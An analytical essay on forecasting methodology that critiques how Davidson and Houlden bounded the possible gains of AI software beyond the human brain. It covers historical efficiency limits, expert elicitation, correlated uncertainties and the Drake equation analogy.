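In a few fields, theorists know the limit, so we can check how close engineers came. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a message can get through a noisy channel almost without errors if the sender uses more than a certain minimum energy per bit, but he didn't say how to build a practical code that does this. If one bit in 100,000 may be wrong, sending bits without any code takes about nine times the minimum for a common type of code. In 1993 Claude Berrou and his colleagues presented turbo codes, which needed only 12% more than the minimum. By 2001 another type of code had come within 1% of the minimum in simulations. Robert Gallager had invented that type in the early 1960s, but engineers largely neglected it for three decades because the computers of the time could barely run it.

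Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned about 0.5% of its fuel's energy into work. Its steam was at about 100°C, for which the theoretical maximum, the Carnot limit, is little more than 20%. Three centuries later, the best gas-fired power stations reach about 64%. Their combustion gases enter the turbine at around 1,600°C, for which the limit is about 84%, so efficiency can rise by at most a factor of 1.3 at that temperature. Better materials raised the limit by allowing higher temperatures, much as better chips might raise the limit on software.

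The efficiency of lighting is measured in lumens per watt, where lumens are a unit of visible brightness. A candle gives about 0.1 lumens per watt, and Thomas Edison's lamps of the early 1880s gave about 2.6. In 2014 the company Cree reported 303 from an LED in its laboratory. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated in 2012 that an ideal source of white light would give between 250 and 370, depending on how faithfully it has to show colours.

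| Technology | Starting point | Total gain | Time taken | Gap to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | No code, 1948 | 9-fold (0.9 OOMs) | 53 years | 1% |
| Heat engines | Newcomen, 1712 | 130-fold (2.1 OOMs) | About 300 years | Factor of 1.3 |
| Electric lamps | Edison, early 1880s | 120-fold (2.1 OOMs) | About 130 years | At most a factor of 1.2 |
| All lamps | Candle | 3,000-fold (3.5 OOMs) | Centuries | The same |

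In each case engineers came very close to the limit, which supports the assumption that a capable enough research effort could eventually do the same with software. The small total gains are much weaker evidence that software has little room to improve. Engines and lamps convert energy, and no machine can convert more than 100% of it, so an engine that starts at 0.5% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of 200. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar example from AI. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed, but other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude.

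In sorting, the limit on software improvement is known, but the room for improvement is large. Putting a million items in order by comparing every pair takes about 5 × 10^11 comparisons. Any method that relies on comparisons needs at least 1.85 × 10^7 in the worst case, so the simple method is 4.4 OOMs from the limit. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, comes within 3% of the limit, so a single idea achieved nearly all of the possible improvement. The size of that improvement depends on the size of the problem. For a billion items, merge sort reduces the number of comparisons by 7.2 OOMs.

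### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison would measure the same kind of quantity as the software model, in the same direction. Training efficiency is a ratio of computation, so percentages capped at 100 and prices that include profits are poor matches. The starting points should also be at similar stages of development. Lamps gained 3.5 OOMs from the candle but only 2.1 from Edison's bulb, and nobody knows whether ASARA will arrive at an early or late stage of software progress. Finally, the periods should contain similar amounts of research, since millions of AI researchers may do the equivalent of sixty years of work on computers in a much shorter time.

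The most relevant cases for estimating how much improvement is possible beyond the brain are those in which engineers overtook biology. Crops typically store about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, while ordinary solar panels convert 20 to 24%, a gain of a little over 1 OOM. The fastest nerves carry signals at about 100 metres per second, while optical fibres carry them at about 200 million, a gain of 6 OOMs. Here too, only the first case measures a share, which cannot exceed 100%.

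A modeller's choice of comparison can make 2 OOMs look like a lot (engines) or 8 look unremarkable (transistors). Listing the comparisons before looking up their gains, and including algorithms that stagnated, will give a wide spread with many small gains and a few very large ones. Such a list can show that gains of 4 or even 10 OOMs would not be unique in the history of technology, but not how likely they are for AI software, because there is no agreed way to decide which technologies belong on the list.

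## Set endpoints where the evidence runs out

Thermodynamics, comparisons with the brain and past progress don't settle how far software could go beyond human learning. A modeller who needs a number for this has to use judgement, and readers may reasonably ask where the number came from. One reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper asked this on LessWrong in August 2025, and Davidson answered at length.

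### The exchange over "3–30 times"

One of the seven possible gains in the paper is "fundamental improvements in the brain's learning algorithm", which Davidson and Houlden put at "maybe 3–30X". Their reasons include the genome's limit on the length of the brain's learning program and evolution's blind search, which often keeps poor solutions, such as a giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started.

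The reader asked how they had chosen the range, and why they hadn't used 300 times or 3 million. The reader said that physical limits such as Landauer's bound barely constrain the figure, and asked what had constrained it instead.

Davidson replied that the reader had found the weakest part of the estimate. He called this factor "especially ungrounded" and described it as the entry for all other possible improvements. He had added it because a reviewer pointed out that there could be further fundamental gains, and leaving them out would have made the estimate too low. For all the gains beyond the brain, he interviewed various people, asked them to guess how large each gain might be, and had others review the results. He conceded that the real uncertainty was far larger than in the simulation, and that a much wider range, with more probability on dramatic explosions, would be fair. He also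 thought someone could improve the estimate substantially with a week of research and interviews.

The reader then asked the same question about better training data, which the paper puts at 3 to 300 times, and about the total of 4 to 10 OOMs above the brain. The reader had read the paper carefully twice and found no argument for that total. Someone else in the discussion replied that it comes from multiplying the seven guesses. That explains the arithmetic, but the same question remains for each factor.

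The reader worried mainly about the paper's presentation. It runs to 40 pages, with equations from economics and a Monte Carlo simulation. The reader expected that most people would not study it closely and would assume that a paper on the size of an explosion contained evidence about its size. Davidson answered that the equations and simulation make his assumptions visible and let others try their own. He also thought the paper had at least as much evidence as earlier work on the subject, including Yudkowsky's. Reviewers had told him that an early draft had too many caveats, and he now wished he had ignored their advice. He added several caveats and removed the word "exactly" from a phrase about how big the explosion would be.

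When the reader said that the paper offered no evidence about the limits, "not even informal argument", Davidson listed five kinds of evidence about the size of an explosion:

- The returns to research, r, may already be below 1, in which case the explosion would be short.
- Ten OOMs is a large gain by historical standards, and r could well fall below 1 on the way there.
- The paper estimates the gap between ASARA and human learning.
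- Three of the gains beyond the brain come with a rough calculation that readers can follow.
- The other gains are guesses by people with relevant expertise. Davidson called these numbers "particularly untrustworthy" but thought they carried some information, because the interviews might have turned up no large gains at all.

### Which points stand

A low r would be evidence about how soon progress slows down, wherever the limit is. The gap between ASARA and human learning is evidence about the limit, but only about the first 2 to 6 OOMs.

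The historical comparison is weak because the record of AI progress is too short to contain a gain of 10 OOMs. The prediction that r will fall on the way is also partly circular, because it is meant to support the ceiling, but r falls in the model because software is approaching that ceiling. With a starting r of 1.2, progress accelerates for one sixth of the distance to the ceiling, so if the ceiling were 60 OOMs away, progress would accelerate for the whole 10 OOMs. Davidson gives one reason for r to fall that doesn't depend on the ceiling, which is that AI researchers could run short of computation for experiments.

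That leaves the calculations and the guesses about specific gains. They are informal arguments, so the reader went too far in saying there were none. But they mostly support the claim that software can beat the brain. The reader was right that arguments about how far it can do so are missing, and Davidson more or less agreed. He wrote that the paper has no explicit argument against an enormous value for some of the factors.

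The complaint about complexity is less convincing. A third participant compared the paper to calculating the area of a square to ten digits when its side length is uncertain by 10%. But Davidson and Houlden advise taking only one significant figure seriously. Without the simulation, their guesses would have been just as uncertain, and readers would have found it harder to see what followed from them.

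Another problem is that the simulation draws the distance to limits from between 6 and 16 OOMs, so a distance of 17 OOMs has a probability of exactly zero. Having no reason to expect 17 doesn't justify treating it as impossible, and Davidson didn't claim that it was. Earlier forecasts had no better support, but that shows at most that the paper is no worse than they were.

### Why the upper end is harder

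A single example can establish that a gain is possible. For instance, building a learner that needs a tenth of the brain's computation would establish a gain of at least 10. An upper bound is a claim about every learner that anyone could build, so no number of examples can establish it. That requires a theorem, or a mechanism that uses up a known share of the resource in every possible design.

We can calculate how much longer the giraffe's laryngeal nerve is than necessary because we know the shortest route between its two ends. Nobody knows how efficient a learning algorithm can be, so the nerve is a reason to expect some waste in the brain's learning algorithm, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

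Experts have been badly wrong about such limits. The usual way to multiply two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, and in 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do substantially better. He reasoned that people had been multiplying for thousands of years and would have found a faster method if there was one. Anatoly Karatsuba, a student at Kolmogorov's seminar, found one within a week. He split each number in half and computed the product from three smaller multiplications instead of four, then broke down each smaller multiplication the same way. For million-digit numbers, this takes about 300 times fewer elementary multiplications. Kolmogorov was a great mathematician working on a far simpler problem than learning, but he was still wrong when he inferred a limit from a lack of examples.

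### Three tests for an endpoint

Modellers can check an endpoint without knowing the true value:

1. Say what would have to be true for the real value to lie beyond the endpoint. If nobody can say, the endpoint has no content that a critic could examine.
2. Say whether the endpoint is a hard limit (a theorem or a law of physics forbids anything beyond it), an extrapolation (a measured relationship continued outside the range of the data) or a judgement (somebody's opinion).
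3. Ask whether the same reasoning would have justified a range ten times wider. If it would, the reasoning did not determine the endpoint.

The table applies these tests to the upper ends of all seven gains. It treats each gain as a saving in computation, which is easier to picture than the upward gains Davidson and Houlden mean.

| Gain over the brain | Range | Basis of the upper end | What a value ten times higher would mean |
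|---|---|---|---|
| More experience | 10–100,000 | Extrapolation from text models | The brain takes in one useful data point every 40 seconds |
| Only relevant learning | 3–10 | Estimate of an expert's study time | An expert spends under 15 minutes a day on relevant learning |
| Better data | 3–300 | Judgement | Ideal material teaches in 30 hours what now takes ten years |
| No biological constraints | 3–100 | Judgement | Those constraints waste 99.9% of the brain's computation |
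| The best of human variation | 3–10 | Extrapolation from IQ differences | AI gains 200 IQ points by the same means, not 100 |
| Fundamental improvements | 3–30 | Judgement | The brain's learning algorithm wastes 99.7% of its computation |
| Better coordination | 3–10 | Judgement | Sharing internal states is worth 100 times the computation |

None of the seven is a hard limit. The estimate for relevant learning does best, because anyone can check it. Thirty years contain about 263,000 hours. If only 1% of them went into learning relevant to AI research, the expert would have put in about 2,600 hours, or 16 months of full-time work, which is too little for most experts. A factor of 100 is therefore hard to believe. But an expert with 10,000 relevant hours would imply a factor of 26, so 10 looks somewhat low. (This assumes that the rest of a person's experience contributes nothing to research,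 which is too harsh on childhood.)

The estimate for human variation also has a stated basis. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the computation in human learning is worth about 30 IQ points, so 100 points correspond to 2^(100/30), or a factor of about 10. They chose to stop at 100 points, though they write that a larger gain might be possible. The same rule gives a factor of about 100 for 200 points.

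"Fundamental improvements" fails the third test. Evolution's blind search, the genome's small size and the possibility of writing knowledge directly into a program would support a range of 3–300 just as well as 3–30. The same goes for the other judgements in the table.

The overall upper end of 10 OOMs above the brain has the same weakness. The paper originally gave the product of the seven upper ends as 12 OOMs and reduced it to 10. Finnveden pointed out on LessWrong that the product was 14. Davidson corrected the figure and also tried a higher upper end, but kept 10 for the main results. A modeller should label an endpoint as a judgement if it stays the same when the calculation behind it changes by a factor of 100.

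### How often stated ranges are too narrow

Even people with good data tend to set their ranges too narrow. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, better values. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is now 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated uncertainty. Physicists can estimate random scatter from their data, but they have to judge how large any undetected fault in the apparatus might be. Modellers have to rely on judgement alone when they set bounds on the limits of software.

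Later studies found the same problem elsewhere. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) examined more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from senior finance executives. The executives gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the market's return, but only 36% of the ranges did. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that people's ranges on factual questions were sometimes only 40% as wide as their knowledge warranted.

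These results suggest roughly how much to widen a range. If errors follow a bell curve, the executives' ranges should have been about 2.7 times as wide, and those in Soll and Klayman's worst cases 2.5 times as wide. Suppose 3–30, which spans one OOM, was meant as an 80% range. Stretching it by these factors around its logarithmic midpoint puts the upper end at about 170 to 220. The lower end drops below 1, which makes no sense for the best possible algorithm, so the modeller would set it to 1. Correcting for ordinary overconfidence could therefore bring the upper end close to the reader's 300, but nowhere near 3 million. However, the executives had long records of past returns. People guessing at the limits of learning have nothing similar, so their ranges may need more stretching.

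Forecasts about AI have a mixed record. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in earlier contests) gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI experts in the tournament gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

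The one-year forecasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were mostly closer. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI system reached 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

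In all the clear misses, forecasters expected too little progress. This is a different fault from setting ranges too narrow, and it is a reason to extend a forecast of AI progress upwards more than downwards. It matters less for the limit on software progress, because software can improve faster than expected and still reach the same limit.

### How to ask experts

Asking experts is sensible when data are missing. Researchers who study expert judgement have developed procedures that reduce some of the usual errors, but Davidson's interviews and subsequent review lacked several of these safeguards.

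**An interviewer can ask for the extremes before the middle.** People who start with a best guess tend to set the ends of the range too close to it. The interviewer first asks for a gain so large that the expert would give it only a 5% chance of being exceeded, then asks the expert to imagine that someone has exceeded it and to explain how. Often the expert thinks of an explanation and raises the number. The low end comes next and the median last. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tried a similar procedure with epidemiologists and ecologists in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010). The experts gave a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, then said how confident they were in the range. When adjusted to a common confidence level of 80%, their ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. They were still overconfident, but much less so than the finance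 executives.

**Experts should give their reasons in writing.** Others can then apply the three tests to an expert's number, and can look for the mistake if a forecast goes wrong. When Epoch AI investigated why forecasters had done badly on Cybench, it could read the explanations that a few dozen of them had left. Davidson and Houlden thank their reviewers by name, but they don't report who guessed what, or why anyone stopped at 30.

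Reviewers can also record what they read, so that anyone relying on a review can see which estimates the reviewer examined closely. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* is a questionnaire that a reviewer completed about an earlier report on how fast AI might advance. It asks which sections the reviewer read and asks for a summary of the central approach. This reviewer had studied the summaries and two sections on computation in depth and skimmed the rest.

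When experts answer separately, their disagreement gives some indication of how uncertain the matter is. If the interviewer mentions an earlier guess, or reviewers receive a draft that already has "3–30X" in it, later answers will cluster around the figures they were told or shown. A reviewer who doesn't object to 30 may have no opinion. Once everyone has answered, the experts can discuss their reasons and then revise their numbers privately.

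**Interviewers can score experts on questions with known answers.** Roger Cooke's method mixes the real questions with others whose answers the interviewer already has or will soon get. A well-calibrated expert who gives 90% ranges for ten such test questions should miss about one, and has a 1.3% chance of missing four or more. The interviewer can then give more weight to the experts who do well. For a software limit, the test questions could concern little-known measurements of algorithmic progress, such as how much computation a particular design change saved.

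Experts can also score their own predictions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives AI about an 80% chance of doing a particular task in each of five areas by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. The author checked the results in August. Someone with views on the limits of learning could make similar predictions, such as whether a company will match a given model's performance with a tenth of its training data within two years.

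No one can score experts' answers about the limit itself, and an expert who forecasts next year's test results well may know nothing about the best possible learning algorithm. A careful elicitation procedure shows what experts know and how much they disagree, but averaging their answers won't produce evidence about the upper end if none of them has any.

### One factor, worked twice

Before choosing numbers for "fundamental improvements", a modeller should define them so that they don't overlap with the other six gains. A learner could have ideal data, plenty of experience and none of the brain's biological constraints, but still use the brain's basic learning algorithm. The factor is how many times more computation this learner would need to match one with the best possible algorithm.

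To justify the lower end of a closed range of 3–30, we would need either an algorithm that beats the brain's by at least a factor of three or a flaw in the brain's algorithm that makes it worse by at least that factor. Nobody has produced either. Cannell, who thinks the brain is close to the best possible learner, would presumably choose a number near 1.

To justify the upper end, the modeller has to show that the brain's algorithm is at least a thirtieth (about 3%) as efficient as the best possible one. Yudkowsky was confident that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient. He meant the software as a whole, so some of the hundredfold gain this implies may belong in other categories. Even so, published opinions about the brain's efficiency fall outside the range at both ends.

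An honest justification would therefore read: "Several people guessed that the gain is about this large. We know of no algorithm that achieves a gain of 3, and we have no argument against 300." This is good enough for a scenario that explores the consequences of a moderate gain, but it doesn't justify a simulation that excludes larger gains.

**With an open upper end.** Here the modeller doesn't name a maximum and instead states how quickly larger gains become less likely. The range starts at 1, since the best algorithm can't be worse than the brain's. A simple choice is

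P(gain > F) = q^(log₁₀ F)

where q is the chance that, if a gain of a certain size is possible, one ten times larger is possible too. The table shows the results for three values of q.

| q | Median gain | Chance of more than 30 | More than 300 | More than 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4 | 20% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 1/2 | 10 | 36% | 18% | 1% |
| 2/3 | 51 | 55% | 37% | 7% |

When q is one half, the median is close to the midpoint of 3–30, but more than a third of the probability lies above 30. Every draw from this distribution is finite, so the model still runs, but very rare, enormous gains make the average gain infinite. The modeller should report the median or the average number of OOMs, which is 1.4.

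The modeller no longer has to rule out values above 30, but does have to defend the choice of q. Someone who thinks that evolution searched thoroughly, and that each further tenfold gain would need another discovery it had missed, might choose one third or less, while someone impressed by how often new algorithms have beaten supposed limits might choose two thirds. No data favour either choice. But experts can estimate q separately and give their reasons if asked, "If a tenfold improvement on the brain's algorithm exists, how likely is it that a hundredfold one does?"

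The open range is the better choice for a simulation. It is just as much a judgement as 3–30, and it widens the combined range for all seven gains, but it doesn't treat larger gains as impossible just because evidence is lacking. It also lets the modeller answer the reader's question with specific chances that a critic can dispute. With q at one half, a gain of more than 3 million has a probability of about 1%, because it would take six or seven successive tenfold improvements, each with an even chance of existing.

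## Combine several uncertain factors into one range

The seven gains that Davidson and Houlden expect beyond the brain multiply together, so their OOMs add up:

| Gain over the brain | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More experience (the brain is undertrained) | 10–100,000 | 1.0–5.0 |
| Only relevant learning | 3–10 | 0.5–1.0 |
| Better data | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
| No biological constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2.0 |
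| The best of human variation | 3–10 | 0.5–1.0 |
| Fundamental improvements | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3–10 | 0.5–1.0 |
| All seven, adding the ends | 7,290–90 trillion | 3.9–14.0 |

The paper rounds the total to 4–14 OOMs but caps it at 10, because 14 seemed too high and some gains may have been counted twice. However, Finnveden suspected that even 14 was too low, because the paper describes relevant learning as worth "at least" 3–10 times. The paper also says that the gains from escaping biological constraints and from fundamental improvements could plausibly exceed their ranges.

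### What adding the ends assumes

The total reaches 14 OOMs only if all seven gains are at the top of their ranges, and 4 only if all seven are at the bottom. If the gains are independent, either extreme is extremely unlikely. For example, the chance that all seven lie in the top tenth of their ranges is one in ten million.

Suppose instead that a modeller draws each gain independently from a log-uniform distribution. The average total is then the sum of the seven midpoints, 8.9 OOMs. A log-uniform range that is w OOMs wide has a variance of w²/12, and the variances of independent quantities add up:

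(4² + 0.52² + 2² + 1.52² + 0.52² + 1² + 0.52²)/12 = 2.0

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.4 OOMs. High draws for some gains usually offset low draws for others, so the middle 90% of totals runs only from 6.6 to 11.2 OOMs. About one draw in 12,000 exceeds 13.

| How the modeller combines the gains | Mean | Middle 90% | Chance of more than 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
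| Draws each one independently | 8.9 | 6.6–11.2 | 24% |
| Makes all seven high or low together | 8.9 | 4.4–13.4 | 39% |
| Uses a flat range of 4–10 | 7.0 | 4.3–9.7 | 0% |

Davidson and Houlden use the range in the bottom row, which doesn't follow from the seven guesses under either assumption. It cuts off at least the top quarter of the probability and puts 43% below 6.6 OOMs, where independent draws put only 5%. The cap lowers the average by about 2 OOMs, or a factor of 80, so it affects more than the extreme case.

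They add the low ends together and the high ends together a second time when they combine the 2–6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning with the 4–10 beyond it. Sampling uniformly from the resulting range of 6–16 gives a middle 90% of 6.5 to 15.5, whereas sampling the two parts separately and adding them gives 7.5 to 14.5. The average is 11 either way, because averages add up whether or not the parts are related. Forethought avoids this second step by treating the gap to human learning as exactly 5 OOMs, which leaves out all the uncertainty about the brain's computation.

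Without the cap, drawing the seven gains and the gap to human learning independently would give an average distance to limits of about 13 OOMs, with the middle 90% of results between roughly 10 and 16.

The same arithmetic shows that the guess about the gain from more experience deserves the most work. That gain accounts for two thirds of the variance above the brain, and its upper end comes from a formula for text models that probably doesn't describe brains. The three gains of 3–10 together account for about 3%, so whether coordination is worth 10 times or 20 makes no noticeable difference to the total.

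### How much the disputed factor matters

The table gives a partial answer to the reader who asked about 300 and 3 million. Only the range for "fundamental improvements" changes between rows, and all the gains are drawn independently. The last row uses the open range from the previous section, in which each further tenfold improvement has a 50% chance of existing.

| Range for fundamental improvements | Mean total | Middle 90% | Chance of more than 10 OOMs |
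|---|---|---|---|
| 3–30 | 8.9 | 6.6–11.2 | 24% |
| 3–300 | 9.4 | 6.9–11.9 | 36% |
| 3–3 million | 11.4 | 7.8–15.1 | 72% |
| 1 upwards, no maximum | 9.4 | 6.5–12.9 | 34% |

Replacing 30 with 300 makes little difference, because the gain from more experience is already uncertain by four OOMs. Replacing it with 3 million makes this guess the largest source of uncertainty in the total and puts most of the probability above the cap. The open range has the same average as 3–300 but a longer tail. It gives about a 2% chance of a total above 14 OOMs, which is impossible under the closed range of 3–30.

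### Independence is an assumption too

The independent draws gave a much narrower range than adding the ends, even though there was no new evidence about learning algorithms. Ferson's *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (1996) warned risk analysts about this. Ferson asked an email list of colleagues what they could say about the product of two numbers if they knew only that one lay between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two thirds of the 55 who replied multiplied the ends and answered 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third suggested drawing both numbers at random from uniform distributions, which gives the same ends but makes values in the middle far more likely, and nothing in the question justifies that.

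Ferson concedes that uniform draws may be reasonable when the unknown is a single fixed number, such as the distance to limits, rather than something that varies from case to case, like people's exposure to a poison. But the result still depends on how the inputs are related. In another of his examples, two quantities have medians of 2 and 5 and vary by about 10% and 20%. Their product exceeds 14 in 6.5% of cases if they are independent, but that share could be anywhere from 0 to 25% if nobody knows how they are related.

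The uncertainty is larger still for the seven gains. Even if a modeller accepts all seven log-uniform ranges, the chance of a total above 10 OOMs could be anywhere from 0 to about 78%, depending on how the gains vary together. It is zero if the gains always offset each other exactly, keeping the total at 8.9 OOMs. It approaches 78% if they usually offset each other to keep the total just above 10 OOMs, and are all low together otherwise. Both arrangements are contrived, but the ranges alone don't rule them out.

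There are better reasons to expect some dependence. If evolution came close to the best possible learner, as Cannell believes, then several of the gains are small for the same reason. A shared cause makes the gains tend to be high together or low together, which widens the range of the total. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of gains, the total's standard deviation rises from 1.4 OOMs to 2.3. But a learner with an ideal algorithm may benefit less from ideal data, which would narrow the range. Nobody has measured these relationships, so a modeller should run at least one version with independent gains and one in which they rise and fall together.

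If modellers know why factors depend on each other, they can build that dependence into the model. Tadepalli's simulation draws its inputs independently, but it uses each draw of one growth rate to calculate two of the ratios, so those ratios vary together.

Whether parameters are independent also depends on which ones the modeller chooses to draw. Davidson and Houlden draw r and p independently. Since r = p/β, where β is the parameter for how fast new ideas get harder to find, a higher p then means a higher β for any given r. If r is 2, a p of 0.3 means that β is 0.15, and a p of 0.6 means that β is 0.3. They argue that the best evidence concerns r directly, so a surprising value of p should change their estimate of β but not of r.

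They make no such link between r and the distance to limits, though their last adjustment to r, which accounts for 3 OOMs of progress before ASARA, depends on that distance. The adjustment gives an r of about 1.1 if the ceiling is 6 OOMs beyond ASARA, and about 1.4 if it is 16 OOMs beyond. A consistent simulation would therefore tend to combine distant ceilings with higher values of r.

### Gains counted twice

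Two gains can also overlap because one definition includes part of the other. Relevant learning and better data are an example. Suppose an expert spent about 26,300 hours, a tenth of the hours in 30 years, learning things that help with AI research. Dropping everything else cuts the hours by a factor of 10. If ideal teaching material could cover the relevant part in about 880 hours, that would cut them by a further factor of 30, for a combined factor of 300.

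Suppose an interviewer asks the expert how much faster people could learn from ideal data. The expert compares 880 hours with the whole 30 years and answers 300 times, which already includes the factor of 10 for relevance. If the modeller multiplies by 10 again, the total becomes 3,000, which would mean a person could become an AI researcher in 88 hours.

Several other pairs in the list overlap similarly. Sharing weights and adjusting all connections together are listed under biological constraints, but they are also improvements to the learning algorithm. The genetic differences that make some people learn faster than others are arguably improvements to the algorithm too.

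Davidson and Houlden mention the risk of double counting but don't say which gains overlap or by how much. Reducing 14 OOMs to 10 removes a factor of about 9,000, which is a lot to attribute to double counting. Even deleting relevant learning, human variation and coordination would remove only 3 OOMs from the upper end, so reaching 10 would also require deleting most of "fundamental improvements". Deleting those three gains would also lower the bottom of the range from 3.9 to 2.4 OOMs, because an overlap inflates low guesses as well as high ones, but the paper lowers only the top. Its cap therefore rests mostly on the other reason, that 14 looked too high, and the paper would be clearer if it said so.

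A modeller can prevent much of this by asking about the gains in a fixed order. The question about data would then be, "If the learner already studies only relevant material, how much more could better material save?" If the interviews are over, the modeller can merge two overlapping gains and choose a new range for them, or subtract the overlap as a separate entry with its own range. For instance, if the figure for better data already includes somewhere between none and all of the gain from relevant learning, the average total falls from 8.9 OOMs to about 8.5. Readers can see and dispute this correction, which they can't do if the modeller only gives a round number at the end.

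### Which distribution to use

With only a lower and an upper end to go on, it seems natural to treat everything in between as equally likely. But for better data, at 3–300 times, this has at least three meanings:

- If every factor is equally likely, the chance of a gain above 30 is 91%.
- If every OOM is equally likely (the log-uniform distribution), the chance is 50%.
- A gain of 3–300 also means that the learner still needs between a third and a three-hundredth of the computation. If every such share is equally likely, the chance is 9%.

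All three versions start from the same lack of knowledge. The log-uniform version's one advantage is that it gives the same answer whether the modeller thinks in gains or in remaining computation. It is a sensible convention for quantities that multiply, but using it still means assuming that a gain between 3 and 30 is exactly as likely as one between 30 and 300, and nobody knows whether that is true.

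Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, conclude that no single distribution can represent ignorance. They propose calculating with every distribution that fits what the analyst does know, and reporting the highest and lowest probabilities. If the analyst trusts only the range of 3.9 to 14 for the total above the brain, the chance of exceeding 10 could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the analyst also trusts the mean of 8.9, the chance is between 0 and 82%. If 8.9 is instead the median, the chance is at most 50%. These bounds are so wide that most modellers will still want to choose a distribution and defend it as a judgement.

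The main decision is then how to treat values beyond the stated ends. A log-normal distribution is a bell curve on a scale of OOMs. Neither it nor a heavy-tailed distribution has a maximum, but extreme values become rare much more slowly in the heavy-tailed one. The table compares the options for better data. In the last two rows, 3–300 is the middle 90%, and in the heavy-tailed version each further factor of ten beyond that range halves the chance of a value that extreme.

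| Distribution | More than 30 | More than 300 | More than 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Log-uniform | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Log-normal | 50% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Heavy-tailed | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

The choice between log-uniform and log-normal distributions hardly affects the total. If each of the seven ranges is the middle 90% of a log-normal distribution, the middle 90% of the total runs from 6.5 to 11.4 OOMs, almost the same as before. This is because the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, whatever their individual distributions. A single heavy-tailed gain makes more difference, as the open range for "fundamental improvements" did.

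A hard cut-off is a strong claim because it gives every value beyond it a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise. If a company built a learner 11 OOMs more efficient than the brain, a model capped at 10 OOMs would still give that result a probability of zero. A cut-off is fine where there is a reason for it, such as the lower end of 1 for the best possible algorithm, but there is no such reason for the upper end.

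Published models differ in how they justify their distributions. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, includes a limit on algorithmic progress, defined as the greatest possible multiple of the 2023 level. The limit has a log-normal distribution, so very high values are unlikely but possible. However, the default range comes from a poll of Epoch's own staff, and choosing a better shape doesn't change the fact that the range wasn't measured. In his own simulation, Tadepalli matches the shape to the evidence. He uses log-normal distributions for two growth rates, with spreads taken from published confidence intervals, and log-uniform or uniform distributions for inputs that have only a range.

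### Lessons from the search for aliens

Astronomers have a similar problem with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. It too multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins and the time a civilisation remains detectable. Many people who use a best guess for each factor get a large number, and then wonder why we see no other civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

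In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from using single guesses for uncertain factors. Their simplest example multiplies nine unknown probabilities, each between 0 and 0.2. Setting each to its midpoint of 0.1 gives a one-in-a-billion chance of intelligent life at any one star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance that it has none is around 10^-44. Drawing each probability at random from its range instead gives a galaxy with no intelligent life 21% of the time.

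In their main calculation, most factors have log-uniform ranges of one to eight OOMs. The rate at which life begins has a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 OOMs, because nobody knows how improbable the necessary chemistry is. The mean number of civilisations is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The calculation gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

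When wide ranges are multiplied, a few enormous draws determine the average, which is why the average here is 27 million while the median is 0.32. The seven gains over the brain show the same effect on a smaller scale. Their product has a median of about 800 million and an average of about 45 billion.

Widening a range isn't always more cautious either. A log-uniform range from 0 to 100 OOMs gives a 90% chance of more than 10 OOMs. In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, Lacki (2016) addresses this problem for the probability P that intelligence evolves at a suitable site. He uses a prior that is uniform in ln(1 − ln P), which allows for extremely small probabilities without giving them nearly all the weight.

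The main objection to the calculation by Sandberg and colleagues is that its result depends largely on one very wide guess, the one for the origin of life. They found that even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, uncertainty about this one leaves a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When one critic reran the model with a log-uniform range for the origin of life taken from published estimates, that chance fell to 0.004%. Defenders can reply that the paper needs only to show that a very low value for this factor is plausible, and that reviving the paradox would take evidence against such values. This is a good reply to someone who claims the galaxy must be full of life, but it gives less support to the figure of 38%, which depends on the 50 OOMs.

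The same critic noticed a bias in the method. A fraction can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0, so extra uncertainty about it mostly lowers the product. This happens even when the uncertainty comes from discovering another way life might begin, which should make life more likely.

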